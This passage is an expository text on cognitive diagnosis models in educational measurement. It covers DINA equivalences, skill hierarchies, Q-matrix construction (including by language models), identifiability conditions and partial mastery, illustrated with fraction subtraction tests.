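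Von Davier (2011), in *Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model*, proved that such a model can still reproduce DINA, for any Q-matrix, if the skills are redefined. In the three-item test from the worked example, this can be done by adding a third skill, C, which a pupil has exactly when they have both A and B, and changing the Q-matrix so that item 3 requires only C. The four possible profiles are then 0, 0, 0 for neither A nor B; 1, 0, 0 for A only; 0, 1, 0 for B only; and 1, 1, 1 for both. Item 3's log-odds are −1.39 without C and −1.39 + 3.58 with it, which gives the same chances of 0.20 and 0.90 as before.

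Every item now requires a single skill, so no item combines skills. Yet each pupil's chance of giving any particular pattern of answers is the same as under DINA. R Documentation's *Determination of a Statistically Equivalent DINA Model* describes a function that builds such a model from any Q-matrix, and gives example code that fits both versions to the answers of 2,000 simulated examinees.

In *The DINA model as a constrained general diagnostic model* (2014), von Davier gives two ways to construct the equivalent model and argues that such results call into question the conclusions researchers draw from any one model's estimates. He extends the result to the log-linear model in *The Log-Linear Cognitive Diagnostic Model (LCDM) as a Special Case* (2014).

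If DINA fits a fraction test well, that doesn't show that pupils solve the problems by combining separate skills, all of which they need. The compensatory version fits exactly as well, and no number of further answers could distinguish the two. Good fit does support the narrower claim that pupils who lack at least one required skill do about equally badly. If pupils with one of two required skills solved 55 percent of the items, DINA would fit poorly.

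A defender of DINA could fairly object that the rewritten model only moves the "and" from the rule for item 3 to the list of profiles, which excludes pupils who have A and B but not C. That exclusion can be tested. Some pupils may know how to borrow and how to find a common denominator but be unable to do both in one problem. If a model that allowed their profile (1, 1, 0) fitted clearly better, DINA would be wrong about those pupils.

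Researchers also need other evidence to find out how examinees reach their answers. In the reasoning tasks that Junker and Sijtsma reanalysed, children also had to explain their answers, and only correct deductions counted. None of the 417 children met this standard on the two longer tasks with disks. The disks differed visibly in size, so children could find some of the right answers just by looking.

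### Skills that build on each other

Often one skill is a prerequisite for another. The *attribute hierarchy method*, which Jacqueline Leighton, Mark Gierl and Steve Hunka developed at the University of Alberta, starts from these prerequisites. Researchers first specify the skills and their order, from theory or by asking pupils to think aloud as they solve problems. They then write items to match, whereas Tatsuoka usually worked with existing tests.

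One hierarchy for algebra has nine skills. Basic arithmetic comes first and leads to two branches. In the first, pupils learn what factors are and then how to apply the rules of factoring. The second begins with substituting numbers into expressions. This leads to a sequence of two skills in reading graphs, another sequence of two in advanced substitution, and one skill in applying rules.

The prerequisites reduce the number of possible profiles for the nine skills from 512 to 58. Pupils who can do arithmetic can have none, one or both of the factoring skills, which makes three possibilities. The second branch has one possibility for those who cannot substitute and 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 for those who can, or 19 in total. Combining the two branches gives 3 × 19 = 57 profiles, and pupils with no skills add one more.

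The method also checks whether pupils' answers follow the order. For each item a pupil solves, the *hierarchy consistency index* is based on the pupil's answers to items that require only some of the same skills. A pupil who solves 3 3/8 − 2 5/6 but fails 3/4 − 3/8 has violated the order once. The index ranges from −1, when every one of these answers is a violation, to 1, when none is. Values above 0.70 indicate a good fit.

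DINA and G-DINA can also use a hierarchy, by giving the impossible profiles a class size of zero. In the algebra example, this reduces the number of class sizes to estimate from 511 to 57. Leaving out a real hierarchy can bias a model's estimates, as Akbay and de la Torre (2020) warn in *Estimation approaches in cognitive diagnosis modeling when attributes are hierarchically structured*. But using a wrong hierarchy also causes errors, because a pupil who learned the skills in an order the hierarchy rules out cannot receive the correct profile.

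Prerequisites also make it harder to tell the rules apart. If nobody can have B without A, having both skills is the same as having B, and having at least one is the same as having A. A DINA item that requires A and B is therefore indistinguishable from an item that requires only B, and a DINO item that accepts either skill is indistinguishable from one that requires only A. The four terms of G-DINA cannot all be estimated either, because no pupils have only B.

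### Choosing a rule for each item

Different items on a test can use different rules. De la Torre proposes fitting G-DINA first and then using a *Wald test* on each item to check whether a simpler rule is adequate. For an item that requires skills A and B, DINA implies that pupils with only A, pupils with only B and pupils with neither all have the same chance of success. The Wald test measures how far the estimated chances depart from this pattern, relative to their uncertainty.

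Suppose G-DINA estimates the chance of a correct answer as 0.20 with neither skill, 0.25 with A only, 0.22 with B only and 0.90 with both, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. DINA sets two differences to zero, which are estimated here as 0.05 and 0.02. Together they give a Wald statistic of 0.5, far below the usual threshold of 6.0 for two restrictions, so the data are compatible with DINA. The additive model requires 0.90 − 0.25 − 0.22 + 0.20 to be zero. The result is 0.63, with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a statistic of about 40 against a threshold of 3.8, so the test rejects the additive model.

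A *likelihood ratio test* compares how well two models fit, which usually requires fitting both the general model and each simpler one. *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test for Item-Level Model Comparison in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* introduces an approximation that requires fitting only the general model. With either test, failing to reject a rule does not show that it is correct. In a small sample, the same item may be compatible with both DINA and the additive model.

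Henson and colleagues looked for suitable rules in 12 fraction subtraction items. Their Q-matrix had three skills: borrowing, separating the whole number from the fraction, and finding a common denominator. Eight of the items required more than one skill. The estimates for 2 − 1/3 resembled DINO, which makes sense because a pupil can solve it either by borrowing to write 2 as 1 3/3 or by converting 2 to 6/3. For 7 − 1 4/3, separating seemed to make no difference, perhaps because pupils rewrite 7 as 5 6/3.

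The estimates for 3 7/8 − 2 resembled DINA, with borrowing and finding a common denominator as the required skills. But a pupil can solve this problem by subtracting 2 from 3, which requires neither skill. The DINA-like pattern may therefore reflect an error in the Q-matrix rather than how pupils combine the two skills.

Using these patterns, Henson and colleagues reduced the number of item parameters from 48 to 35. They compared the two versions with *information criteria*, which measure how well a model fits and add a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better. The Akaike criterion (AIC) was slightly lower for the full model (22,541) than for the reduced model (22,546). The Bayesian criterion (BIC), whose penalty is larger in large samples, was lower for the reduced model (22,745) than for the full model (22,813).

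The AIC result may be an artefact of duplicated data. The 2,144 examinees may be 536 pupils counted four times. If so, the analysis also counted the full model's advantage in fit four times. Dividing that advantage by four would reverse the AIC result, and both criteria would then favour the reduced model.

General models need a lot of data because they divide the examinees into more groups. If 400 pupils are spread evenly over the eight combinations of three required skills, DINA estimates the guessing probability from the 350 pupils who lack at least one skill, while G-DINA has only 50 pupils for each combination. If the pupils' profiles were known and the probability being estimated was 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.02 for DINA and almost 0.06 for G-DINA. In practice the errors are larger because the profiles are uncertain and some combinations are rare. Some of Henson and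 colleagues' estimates had large standard errors even with data from 2,144 examinees.

A simpler rule can classify pupils better than a general one if it is roughly right. In 2016, Ma, Iaconangelo and de la Torre found in simulations and real data that choosing a rule for each item with the Wald test led to more correct classifications than using G-DINA throughout. The advantage was greatest when samples were small and items were poor. According to von Davier and Lee's handbook, the standard estimation methods work best with at least several hundred examinees. A single school class is much smaller. This is one reason to use nonparametric classification, which compares answers directly with the ideal responses.

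## Where does the table of required skills come from, and when is it good enough?

Three published Q-matrices list different skills for the problem 3 7/8 − 2. De la Torre's five-skill table lists only separating the whole number from the fraction, while Henson and colleagues list borrowing and finding a common denominator. A third table, which de la Torre and Chia-Yi Chiu used in 2016, lists separating and basic fraction subtraction. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* uses this third table as its reference. The tables differ partly because they draw on different lists of skills, but all three lists include separating, and Henson and colleagues still leave it out for this problem.

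### Curricula, experts and pupils thinking aloud

In *Expert-Based Attribute Identification and Validation on Fraction Subtraction*, Akbay, Terzi and colleagues (2018) built a table for sixth-graders in Turkey. Together with four mathematics teachers and a specialist in mathematics education, they drew up candidate skills from textbooks, the national curriculum and research on fractions. The teachers and the specialist then solved 20 trial items step by step, using methods taught in state schools, to check which skills each item required. Finally, between 12 and 20 pupils solved each item, wrote down every calculation and explained their thinking. If pupils used a skill that was missing from the list, the researchers had reason to revise the list.

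The final list of six skills includes converting a mixed number to an improper fraction but leaves out borrowing, the skill Ana lacks. Akbay and colleagues argue that a skill list written for one curriculum may not be useful under another.

How much experts agree on which skills each item requires depends on the subject. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) describes their agreement as often low. In physics it can be high. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compares two teams' tables for a 30-item mechanics test with three skills, and the tables differ on only three items.

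The required skills are harder to specify for reading. In *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, Fan, Bialo and Li (2026) used a reading test with 20 items and five skills: vocabulary, syntax, extracting explicit information, connecting and synthesizing, and making inferences. An earlier study had built the test's Q-matrix from students' thinking aloud and expert judgment, then checked it against students' answers. Four experienced teachers of English reading had also each filled in the table after a training session. Fan and colleagues compared each teacher's table with the validated one using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. All four values were between 0.42 and 0.63. The teachers' judgments probably helped to shape the validated table, so other experts might agree with it even less.

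### Language models in place of experts

Fan and colleagues gave the same training materials to several language models. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.63, higher than any of the teachers, but the other four models scored between 0.12 and 0.33. Newer versions did worse in January 2026, when the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.42, below every teacher. ChatGPT 5.2 marked no item as requiring vocabulary or syntax. Its stated reason was that none depended on rare words or complex sentences. In the validated table, 11 of the 20 items require vocabulary and five require syntax.

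Fractions are easier for language models. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis* tested four models on 11 fraction subtraction items with four skills, and ran each setting 100 times. When the models filled in the whole table at once, a majority vote over the runs matched 88 percent of the reference table's 44 entries on average. When they solved the items step by step and labelled each step with a skill, the vote matched 81 percent. Some of the differences are not clearly errors, because the reference table assigns skills by type of item and may list simplifying for an item whose numbers leave nothing to simplify.

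The tables also changed from run to run. On average, 25 percent of the entries varied across the 100 runs when the models filled in the table at once, and 41 percent when they worked step by step. Wrong answers do not explain the variation, because three of the four models solved at least 98 percent of the items. A Q-matrix built from a single run is therefore one of many that the same language model might have produced.

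Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since the experts may be wrong. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) cites a study of a 26-item thermodynamics test in which a language model's table fitted about 600 sets of answers better than the experts' table did. For AI benchmarks, which have many more items, researchers either use a language model to name the skills or derive the table from text embeddings (numerical representations of the items' wording), as in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026).

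### Profiles that a test cannot tell apart

A Q-matrix can be correct in every entry and still be unable to support a diagnosis. Suppose item 1 requires skill A, and items 2 and 3 require both A and B. Under DINA, a pupil who lacks A can only guess at all three items, whether or not they have B. The model therefore predicts the same chance of a correct answer on each item for pupils with neither skill and pupils with only B.

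For example, a pupil in each of two imaginary schools gets all three items wrong. Every item has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2.

| Profile | Chance of three wrong answers | Share in school 1 | Share in school 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.512 | 10% | 40% |
| A only | 0.064 | 10% | 10% |
| B only | 0.512 | 40% | 10% |
| Both skills | 0.001 | 40% | 40% |

Bayes' rule gives the pupil in school 1 a 78 percent chance of having skill B and the pupil in school 2 a 20 percent chance. The two pupils gave the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from the class sizes. Testing more pupils would not let us estimate those sizes. In both schools, 50 percent of pupils lack A, 10 percent have only A and 40 percent have both, so each pattern of answers is as common in one school as in the other.

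The EM algorithm hides this problem. When two profiles have the same likelihood, the algorithm divides each pupil's posterior probability between them in proportion to their current class sizes, so the ratio of those sizes never changes. If it starts with "B only" four times as common as "neither skill", it will finish with the same ratio.

A Q-matrix is *complete* if every skill profile has its own pattern of ideal responses. Under DINA, this means each skill needs at least one item that requires only that skill. The validated reading table is not complete, because all three of its inference items also require vocabulary. Under DINA, the answers of a reader with a poor vocabulary would therefore give no evidence about inference.

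In *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying simulated 5,000 examinees on a six-item test. Two items required the first skill, two the first and second, and two the second and third. They fitted the DINA model ten times from random starting values. For examinees with no right answers, the estimated probability of having the third skill ranged from 4 to 89 percent, though the true figure was about 3 percent. The share of all examinees misclassified on that skill ranged from 19 to 44 percent.

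Their remedy is to leave some skills undiagnosed. The method groups the skill profiles that the test cannot tell apart, and gives a verdict on a skill only if the examinee's answers determine it regardless of how common each profile is within its group. In the simulation, this left 56 percent of examinees without a verdict on the third skill but reduced the error rate to 4 percent. A teacher might prefer no verdict to one that depends on the computer's starting values.

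Prerequisites can make single-skill items unnecessary. If nobody can have skill B without skill A, an item that requires both is enough to detect B. Song, Wang and Ding (2024) write in *Q-matrix theory and its applications in cognitive diagnostic assessment* that in such cases the table must include, for each skill, an item that requires that skill and its prerequisites.

### Pupils who got every fraction wrong

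Lawrence DeCarlo's 2011 reanalysis of the data reported the odd result mentioned earlier, in which DINA credits pupils with most of the skills even though they got every fraction item wrong. The cause was the Q-matrix, which R Documentation's *fraction.subtraction.qmatrix* reproduces. Only two skills are tested on their own, subtracting numerators (6/7 − 4/7, for example) and separating the whole number from the fraction (3 7/8 − 2). The other six skills, including borrowing and finding a common denominator, appear only in items that also require subtracting numerators.

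A pupil who can neither subtract nor separate therefore has an ideal response of wrong on every item, whichever of the other six skills the pupil has. The test cannot distinguish between these 64 profiles. In total, the 256 possible profiles produce only 58 different patterns of ideal responses.

The diagnosis of the six skills then depends on the estimated share of pupils in each latent class. De la Torre and Douglas's model with unrelated skills estimated that most pupils could borrow and that even more could find a common denominator. A pupil who got no answers right would still have roughly those probabilities of having each skill, so a report with a cutoff of 0.5 would credit the pupil with both.

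The higher-order model gives a more sensible result. A pupil who fails everything probably has low general ability, and so probably cannot borrow. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that one general ability affects all the skills, because the pupil's answers contain no direct evidence about borrowing.

Test writers could create some of the missing single-skill items. "Fill in the blank: 7 3/5 = 6 ?/5" requires borrowing without any subtraction, and "3/4 = ?/8" does the same for common denominators. Akbay and colleagues asked their experts to include every possible single-skill item, but Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying consider complete tables often infeasible. In reading, for instance, it is hard to imagine an inference item that requires no vocabulary.

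### Three conditions for DINA

Completeness lets a test separate the profiles when the slips, guesses and class sizes are known. Estimating those numbers takes more. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that, if every profile occurs among the examinees, the DINA model is identifiable exactly when its Q-matrix meets three conditions:

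1. Each skill has at least one item that requires only that skill.
2. Each skill appears in at least three items.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.

The two small tables below both meet the first two conditions, but only the first meets the third.

| Item | Passing table: A | Passing table: B | Failing table: A | Failing table: B |
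|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without items 1 and 2, the columns are 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 in the passing table, but both are 1, 1, 1 in the failing table. The last three items in the failing table therefore only separate pupils who have both skills from everyone else. Only the answers to items 1 and 2 can help divide the others into "neither", "A only" and "B only", and they give four equations for five unknowns (two guessing probabilities and three class sizes). Replacing item 3 with an item that requires only A would repair the test.

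Gu and Xu simulated a longer version of the failing table, with one item for each skill and eight items that required both. Even with 100,000 examinees, they found two sets of estimates that fitted the answers equally well. The guessing probabilities for the first two items were both 0.20 in one set, which was correct, and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other.

The three-item test used earlier to demonstrate DINA fails the second condition because each skill appears in only two items. Its slips and guesses had to be given in advance, since no number of pupils would have been enough to estimate them. Twelve well-chosen items can meet all three conditions for eight skills, but the fraction test, which has 20 items for eight skills, fails the first. The reference table for the shorter fraction test and all 2,000 tables that the language models produced for it also fail the first condition. The same three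 conditions apply when items award partial credit, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023).

General models such as G-DINA can sometimes work without single-skill items. If pupils with only B do somewhat better than pupils with neither skill on an item that requires both, that item provides evidence about B. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) describes tables for which this works for almost all parameter values, a property called *generic identifiability*. The exceptions include parameter values that make items follow the DINA rule exactly.

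Generic identifiability can also depend on how the skills are related. If two items require only skill A and two require only skill B, DINA's parameters are identifiable when the skills are correlated but not when they are independent. In Gu and Xu's simulations, the closer the skills were to independence, the more slowly the estimates improved with sample size.

### Learning the table from the answers

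Researchers can also treat the whole Q-matrix as unknown and estimate it from the answers. For DINA, Gu and Xu proved that the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient for the Q-matrix to be identifiable. When they hold and there are enough examinees, the answers determine every entry of the table, but not the order or names of its columns. A person still has to look at the items marked in a column and decide whether the skill they share is borrowing or something else.

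A table estimated from a limited sample can contain many errors. Chin (2024), in *Evaluation of CDM and RBM Methods to Estimate Small Q-matrices*, simulated answers to 20 items and compared three estimation methods. With three fairly strongly correlated skills and 2,000 examinees, the best method recovered 99 percent of the entries. With five uncorrelated skills and 1,000 examinees, two of the methods recovered only 65 percent, while the third, a simple neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, recovered 83 percent. A table of all zeros would also have scored 65 percent, because 65 of the 100 entries in the true table are zeros.

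### Correcting doubtful entries

Usually researchers have a table from experts and only want to find its mistakes. De la Torre and Chiu's method from 2016 considers each possible set of required skills for an item. It divides the pupils into groups according to which of those skills they have, and measures how much the chance of success varies between the groups. This *discrimination index* is

ς² = Σ_g w_g · (P_g − P̄)²

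where w_g is the share of pupils in group g, P_g is their chance of success, and P̄ is the average chance over all pupils. Suppose that an item really requires A and B, with chances of 0.20 for pupils who lack either skill and 0.90 for those who have both, and that all combinations of A, B and an irrelevant skill C are equally common.

| Skills listed for the item | Discrimination index | Share of the maximum |
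|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0% |
| A | 0.031 | 33% |
| B | 0.031 | 33% |
| A and B | 0.092 | 100% |
| A, B and C | 0.092 | 100% |

Adding a skill never lowers the index, so the method picks the shortest list of skills that reaches a set share of the maximum, typically 95 percent. In this example, that list is A and B. The cutoff is below 100 percent because, in real data, chance differences between groups make irrelevant skills look slightly useful.

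The method is partly circular, because it uses the doubtful table to estimate which skills the pupils have. Later procedures by Pablo Nájera and colleagues reduce this problem by correcting part of the table, refitting the model and repeating until the table stops changing. Their Hull method replaces the fixed cutoff with a search for the point after which further skills add little.

Both the discrimination index and the Hull method suggested removing three entries from the reference table for the 11 fraction items. Two of these entries listed simplifying as a required skill, and the language models had usually left them out too. The case for changing an entry is fairly strong when a statistical method and a separate analysis of the items agree on it.

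For the mechanics test, a similar check suggested adding skills to at least a dozen of the 30 items, including several on which both teams had agreed. At least seven items would have gone from requiring one skill to requiring all three. These changes would have left the test without many of the single-skill items that make a diagnosis possible. The check may have suggested extra skills because students who are good at one part of mechanics tend to be good at the others, so those skills help predict success even on items that do not require them.

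DeCarlo proposed a Bayesian approach in 2012. The researcher fixes the entries that seem certain and gives each doubtful one a prior probability of being 1, such as 50 percent. The analysis then estimates the doubtful entries together with the rest of the model. With a 50 percent prior, if the answers are nine times as probable with a 1 as with a 0, the entry's probability of being 1 rises to 90 percent. The results show which entries remain doubtful, but the method cannot correct an entry that the researcher wrongly treated as certain.

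Language models can also use statistical results. In *Leveraging LLM Tool Calling for Automating Q-Matrix Construction in Cognitive Diagnosis Analysis*, two language models drafted tables for a 13-item social anxiety questionnaire and revised them after receiving the fitted item parameters. The revision slightly improved one model's agreement with the established table. The results were comparable to those of the discrimination index.

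### What a wrong entry does to the diagnosis

Omitting a required skill makes an item's slip look too high, as with 3/4 − 3/8 in the five-skill table. Suppose that an item requires A and B, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, but the table lists only B. If the four profiles are equally common, half of the pupils who have B lack A and solve the item 20 percent of the time, so the apparent slip rises to 0.45. Listing an unnecessary skill makes the guess look too high. If the item requires only A but the table lists both, correct answers from pupils with only A are counted as guesses, and with the same rates the apparent guess rises to 0.43. André Rupp and Jonathan Templin found both effects in simulations in 2008. They also found high misclassification rates for profiles with combinations of skills that they had deleted from the table.

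The three-item test, with one item for A, one for B and one for both, shows how much an error in the table can matter. With the correct table, known slip and guess rates, and ties broken at random, the most probable profile is the true one for 74 percent of pupils. If the table omits A from item 3 and nothing else changes, this falls to 63 percent. The drop is largest for pupils with only B, from 79 to 14 percent, because they usually fail item 3, and under the wrong table that failure counts as evidence that they lack B.

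If the slip for item 3 is also raised to 0.45, as the wrong table would suggest, overall accuracy recovers to 72 percent. The model then gives little weight to a failure on item 3 and relies on item 2 instead. A single wrong entry may therefore do little harm if other items measure the same skill well. Researchers may also notice the mistake because the slip is high.

Several disputed entries can have a much larger effect. One language model's table for the 11 fraction items matched the reference table on 36 of the 44 entries, and under DINA it fitted the answers of 536 pupils slightly better than the reference did. But when *Reasoning-Trace Analysis* used G-DINA to compare the diagnoses, only 64 percent of the pupils received the same profile from both tables, and about 190 received different ones.

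## What does calling a skill "mastered" assume?

Even if every entry in a Q-matrix is right, saying that Ana has mastered the subtraction of numerators depends on assumptions about what a skill is and how pupils use it. DINA and most related models make the same assumptions, which sometimes don't fit how pupils behave.

### Present or absent

Each skill has the value 1 (mastered) or 0 (not mastered), so all pupils with an item's required skills have the same chance of solving it. A pupil who learned to borrow last week is assumed to be as likely to solve 7 3/5 − 4/5 as one who has borrowed without effort for two years.

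If pupils differ in a skill by degrees, the model still divides them into two groups, and the threshold between the groups depends on who takes the test. Bolt and Kim (2018), in *Parameter Invariance and Skill Attribute Continuity in the DINA Model*, found in real data that the threshold for mastery tended to be higher in more able populations.

Suppose, for example, that every item on a long test requires only borrowing. Weak pupils solve 10 percent of the items, average pupils 50 percent and strong pupils 90 percent. Two schools take the test, and a researcher fits DINA to each school's results separately.

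| | Weaker school | Stronger school |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, middling and strong pupils | 60%, 20%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| Pupils the model counts as masters | Middling and strong | Strong only |
| Share of masters | 40% | 60% |
| Guess | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Slip | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With only two classes, the model fits best if it merges the middling pupils with the smaller of the other two groups. In the weaker school, the "masters" are half middling and half strong, so they solve 70 percent of the items on average and the slip parameter is 0.30. In the stronger school, the middling pupils join the weak ones and raise the guess parameter to 0.30. A pupil who solves half the items is therefore classed as a master in the weaker school and a non-master in the stronger one.

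If the two columns describe one school in September and in June, the separate analyses show the share of masters rising from 40 to 60 percent. With a fixed line below the middling pupils, the share would rise from 40 to 80 percent, and with one above them, from 20 to 60. Either way, the true growth is 40 points, twice what the separate analyses show. Fitting one model to both tests would set a single line, but its position would still depend on the mix of pupils.

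For this reason, Bolt and Kim warn about measuring growth and about studies of *differential item functioning*, which check whether an item is harder for one group than for equally skilled members of another. The items in the example would look biased because their slip and guess rates differ between the schools, even though equally able pupils have the same chance of answering correctly at either school.

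A model can give each skill several levels, such as none, some and full, instead of only mastered or not mastered. *A Diagnostic Classification Model for Polytomous Attributes* (Bao, 2019) compared such a model with a yes-or-no version on a test of four mathematical problem-solving skills for special education students, and found that the model with several levels fitted better. Adding levels also increases the number of possible profiles. Eight skills with three levels each give 6,561 profiles, compared with 256 when each skill has two.

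Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2022), in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, go further and give each pupil a mastery score d_k between 0 and 1 for each skill. On each new item, the pupil has skill k available with probability d_k. For DINA, the chance of success becomes

P(x_j = 1 | d) = g_j + (1 − s_j − g_j) · d₁^q_j1 · d₂^q_j2 · … · d_K^q_jK

With a slip of 0.1, a guess of 0.2 and mastery scores of 0.8 and 0.5 for the two required skills, the probability of a correct answer is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. If every mastery score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary DINA.

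A mastery score of 0.5 differs from a 50 percent posterior probability in DINA, which expresses only uncertainty about which of two groups a pupil belongs to. On six items that require only borrowing, with the same slip and guess, a master solves exactly three 1.5 percent of the time and a non-master 8 percent. If the two groups are equally common, a pupil with three right answers therefore has an 85 percent chance of being a non-master under DINA. A pupil with a mastery score of 0.5 would solve exactly three 30 percent of the time, but DINA has no group for such a pupil, so it classifies them with fair confidence even though they fit neither group.

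When Shang and colleagues fitted both versions to the fraction test, partial mastery fitted much better overall, but the evidence for it varied by skill. Most pupils' scores for borrowing and for finding a common denominator lay near 0 or 1, as DINA assumes. Scores for separating the whole number from the fraction were more spread out. For 3 7/8 − 2, which requires only that skill in their Q-matrix, the guessing probability fell from 0.26 under DINA to 0.08 under partial mastery. Some of the correct answers that count as guesses under DINA may therefore have come from pupils who could separate the whole number from the fraction some of the time.

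On an English grammar test with 2,922 examinees, most scores for all three skills were in the middle, which is consistent with partial mastery. Jonathan Templin and Laine Bradshaw had interpreted the same exam differently. In *The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models*, they say a curious result in the data prompted them to develop a test of whether skills build on each other, while still treating each skill as either present or absent. Reading researchers would probably favor partial mastery, since they generally regard subskills as continuous, as Liu and Bian (2021) note in *Model Selection for Cogitative Diagnostic Analysis of the Reading Comprehension Test*.

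How much the choice of model affects classification depends on whether pupils can partially master a skill. In simulations with three skills and 500 examinees who could have partial mastery, Shang and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as mastery. DINA misclassified 22 to 29 percent of the skills, and the partial-mastery model 18 to 28 percent. When each skill was either mastered or not, the partial-mastery model did at most about one percentage point worse than DINA.

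Partial mastery has its own theoretical difficulties. The first proof about recovering such a model's parameters came only in 2026, in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models*. It shows that, under conditions on the Q-matrix, unlimited data narrow the item parameters to finitely many possibilities for almost all true values, but not necessarily to one. It is also unclear how much these models differ from non-diagnostic ones. *A Comparison of Mixed and Partial Membership Diagnostic Classification Models* concludes that partial-membership models are similar, and perhaps equivalent, to sufficiently complex IRT models with several abilities. Shang and colleagues had already argued that their scores have a direct meaning as levels of mastery, whereas an ability on an unbounded scale needs a cutoff before it gives a diagnosis. But a teacher would also need a cutoff to decide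 whether a mastery score of 0.6 means Ana should join the borrowing lesson.

### Having the parts is enough

Under DINA, a pupil who has every skill an item requires will answer it correctly, apart from slips. This assumes that combining the skills requires no additional skill.

In the earlier test, item 1 requires A, item 2 requires B and item 3 requires both, with a slip of 0.1, a guess of 0.2 and equally common profiles. If a pupil solves items 1 and 2 but fails item 3, a teacher might well conclude that the pupil knows A and B but cannot combine them. DINA has no profile for a pupil like that, and it gives only a 20 percent probability that the pupil has both skills.

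Adding a skill C, the ability to combine A with B, fixes this. Only pupils who have both A and B can have C, and item 3 now requires all three skills. The last column assumes that the five resulting profiles are equally common.

| Profile | Likelihood | Posterior under DINA | Posterior with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.032 | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| A only | 0.144 | 35.9% | 13.7% |
| B only | 0.144 | 35.9% | 13.7% |
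| A and B, cannot combine | 0.648 | no such profile | 61.8% |
| A and B, can combine | 0.081 | 20.2% | 7.7% |

The original model can also lead to contradictory advice. "A only" and "B only" tie for the most probable profile, so a program that picks the most probable one would choose between them at random and might send the pupil to a lesson on a skill they already have. But when the skills are considered separately, A and B each have a 56 percent probability of being mastered, so a report with a cutoff of 50 percent would credit the pupil with both and suggest no lesson.

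One item is not enough to diagnose C. If many pupils who know A and B fail item 3, we cannot tell from their answers whether they lack C or the item has a high slip rate. The test needs several items that require combining, preferably including some that require little else.

In *The Composition Effect in Symbolizing*, Hefferman and Koedinger (1997) gave algebra story problems to 79 ninth-graders near Pittsburgh. In one, Ann is 800 yards from a dock and rows towards it for m minutes at 40 yards a minute, and pupils have to write an expression for her remaining distance. Only 13 percent wrote 800 − 40m. They compared such problems with versions split into two parts, to test whether the whole was harder than both parts together. Hints that spelled out the arithmetic in words made a difference of only about 3 percentage points, so understanding the story was probably not the main obstacle.

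Koedinger and McLaughlin (2016), in *Closing the Loop with Quantitative Cognitive Task Analysis*, report results for another problem, in which a teacher has 62 girls and f fewer boys than girls, and pupils must write an expression for the total number of students. When the problem was split into two parts, 75 percent could write 62 + b for the total with b boys, and 70 percent could write 62 − f for the number of boys. If the two successes were independent, 53 percent would manage both. The figure would be lowest, at 45 percent, if no pupil failed both parts. Only 13 percent wrote 62 + 62 − f when given the whole problem.

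Koedinger and McLaughlin estimated that a pupil who could write both parts had only a 25 percent chance of writing the whole. If the Q-matrix listed only the two parts, DINA would need a slip of about 0.75 to account for this. Koedinger and McLaughlin suggest that pupils lacked the skill of putting one algebraic expression inside another, and they isolated that skill in exercises with no story, such as "Substitute 62-f for b in 62+b."

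Not every two-part problem needs the skill of combining. For the problem with the answer 5 · 12 · c, the success rate was 52 percent, exactly the rate predicted from its parts, and for the one with the answer 5h − 7, it was well above the predicted rate. Pupils may know such common forms as a whole. A Q-matrix should therefore list combining only for the items that need it, and deciding which ones do requires evidence about each item.

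Very high slips can also have other causes. *Enhancing Spatial Ability Assessment* reports slips between 0.89 and 0.97 on four items of a test in which people mentally assemble objects. The higher-order DINA estimates imply that people with all the listed skills do worse on these items than people who lack at least one. Being unable to combine the skills could explain why masters fail, but hardly why others do better, so the skill list or the Q-matrix is more likely to be wrong.

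### Independent answers

The models treat a pupil's answers as independent within a profile, an assumption often called *local independence*.

Two questions about the same diagram can break this assumption, because a pupil who misreads the diagram will probably get both wrong. Ignoring this dependence makes the diagnosis overconfident, whether the answers are right or wrong. Suppose that both questions require only skill A, half of the pupils have it, and the slip and guess are again 0.1 and 0.2. In the extreme case where the two answers always agree, the second adds no information, so the correct probability that a pupil has A is 11 percent after two wrong answers and 82 percent after two right ones. The model gives 1.5 percent and 95 percent, because it counts the second answer as new evidence.

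Treating a skill as yes-or-no when it varies by degree has a similar effect. In the weaker school from the earlier example, the supposed masters fail 30 percent of the items. If their answers were independent, they would fail both items in any pair 9 percent of the time. They actually fail both 13 percent of the time, the average of 25 percent for the middling half and 1 percent for the strong half. Researchers can look for such problems by comparing how often pupils fail both items in a pair with how often the model predicts they will.

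If answers depend on each other because the questions share a diagram or reading passage, the simplest fix is to score those questions as one item with partial credit. Another is to add a term for each passage that raises or lowers a pupil's chances of answering all its questions correctly. If the dependence runs through the whole test, a continuous variable can account for some of it, as in the full reparameterized unified model.

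### A profile that stays fixed

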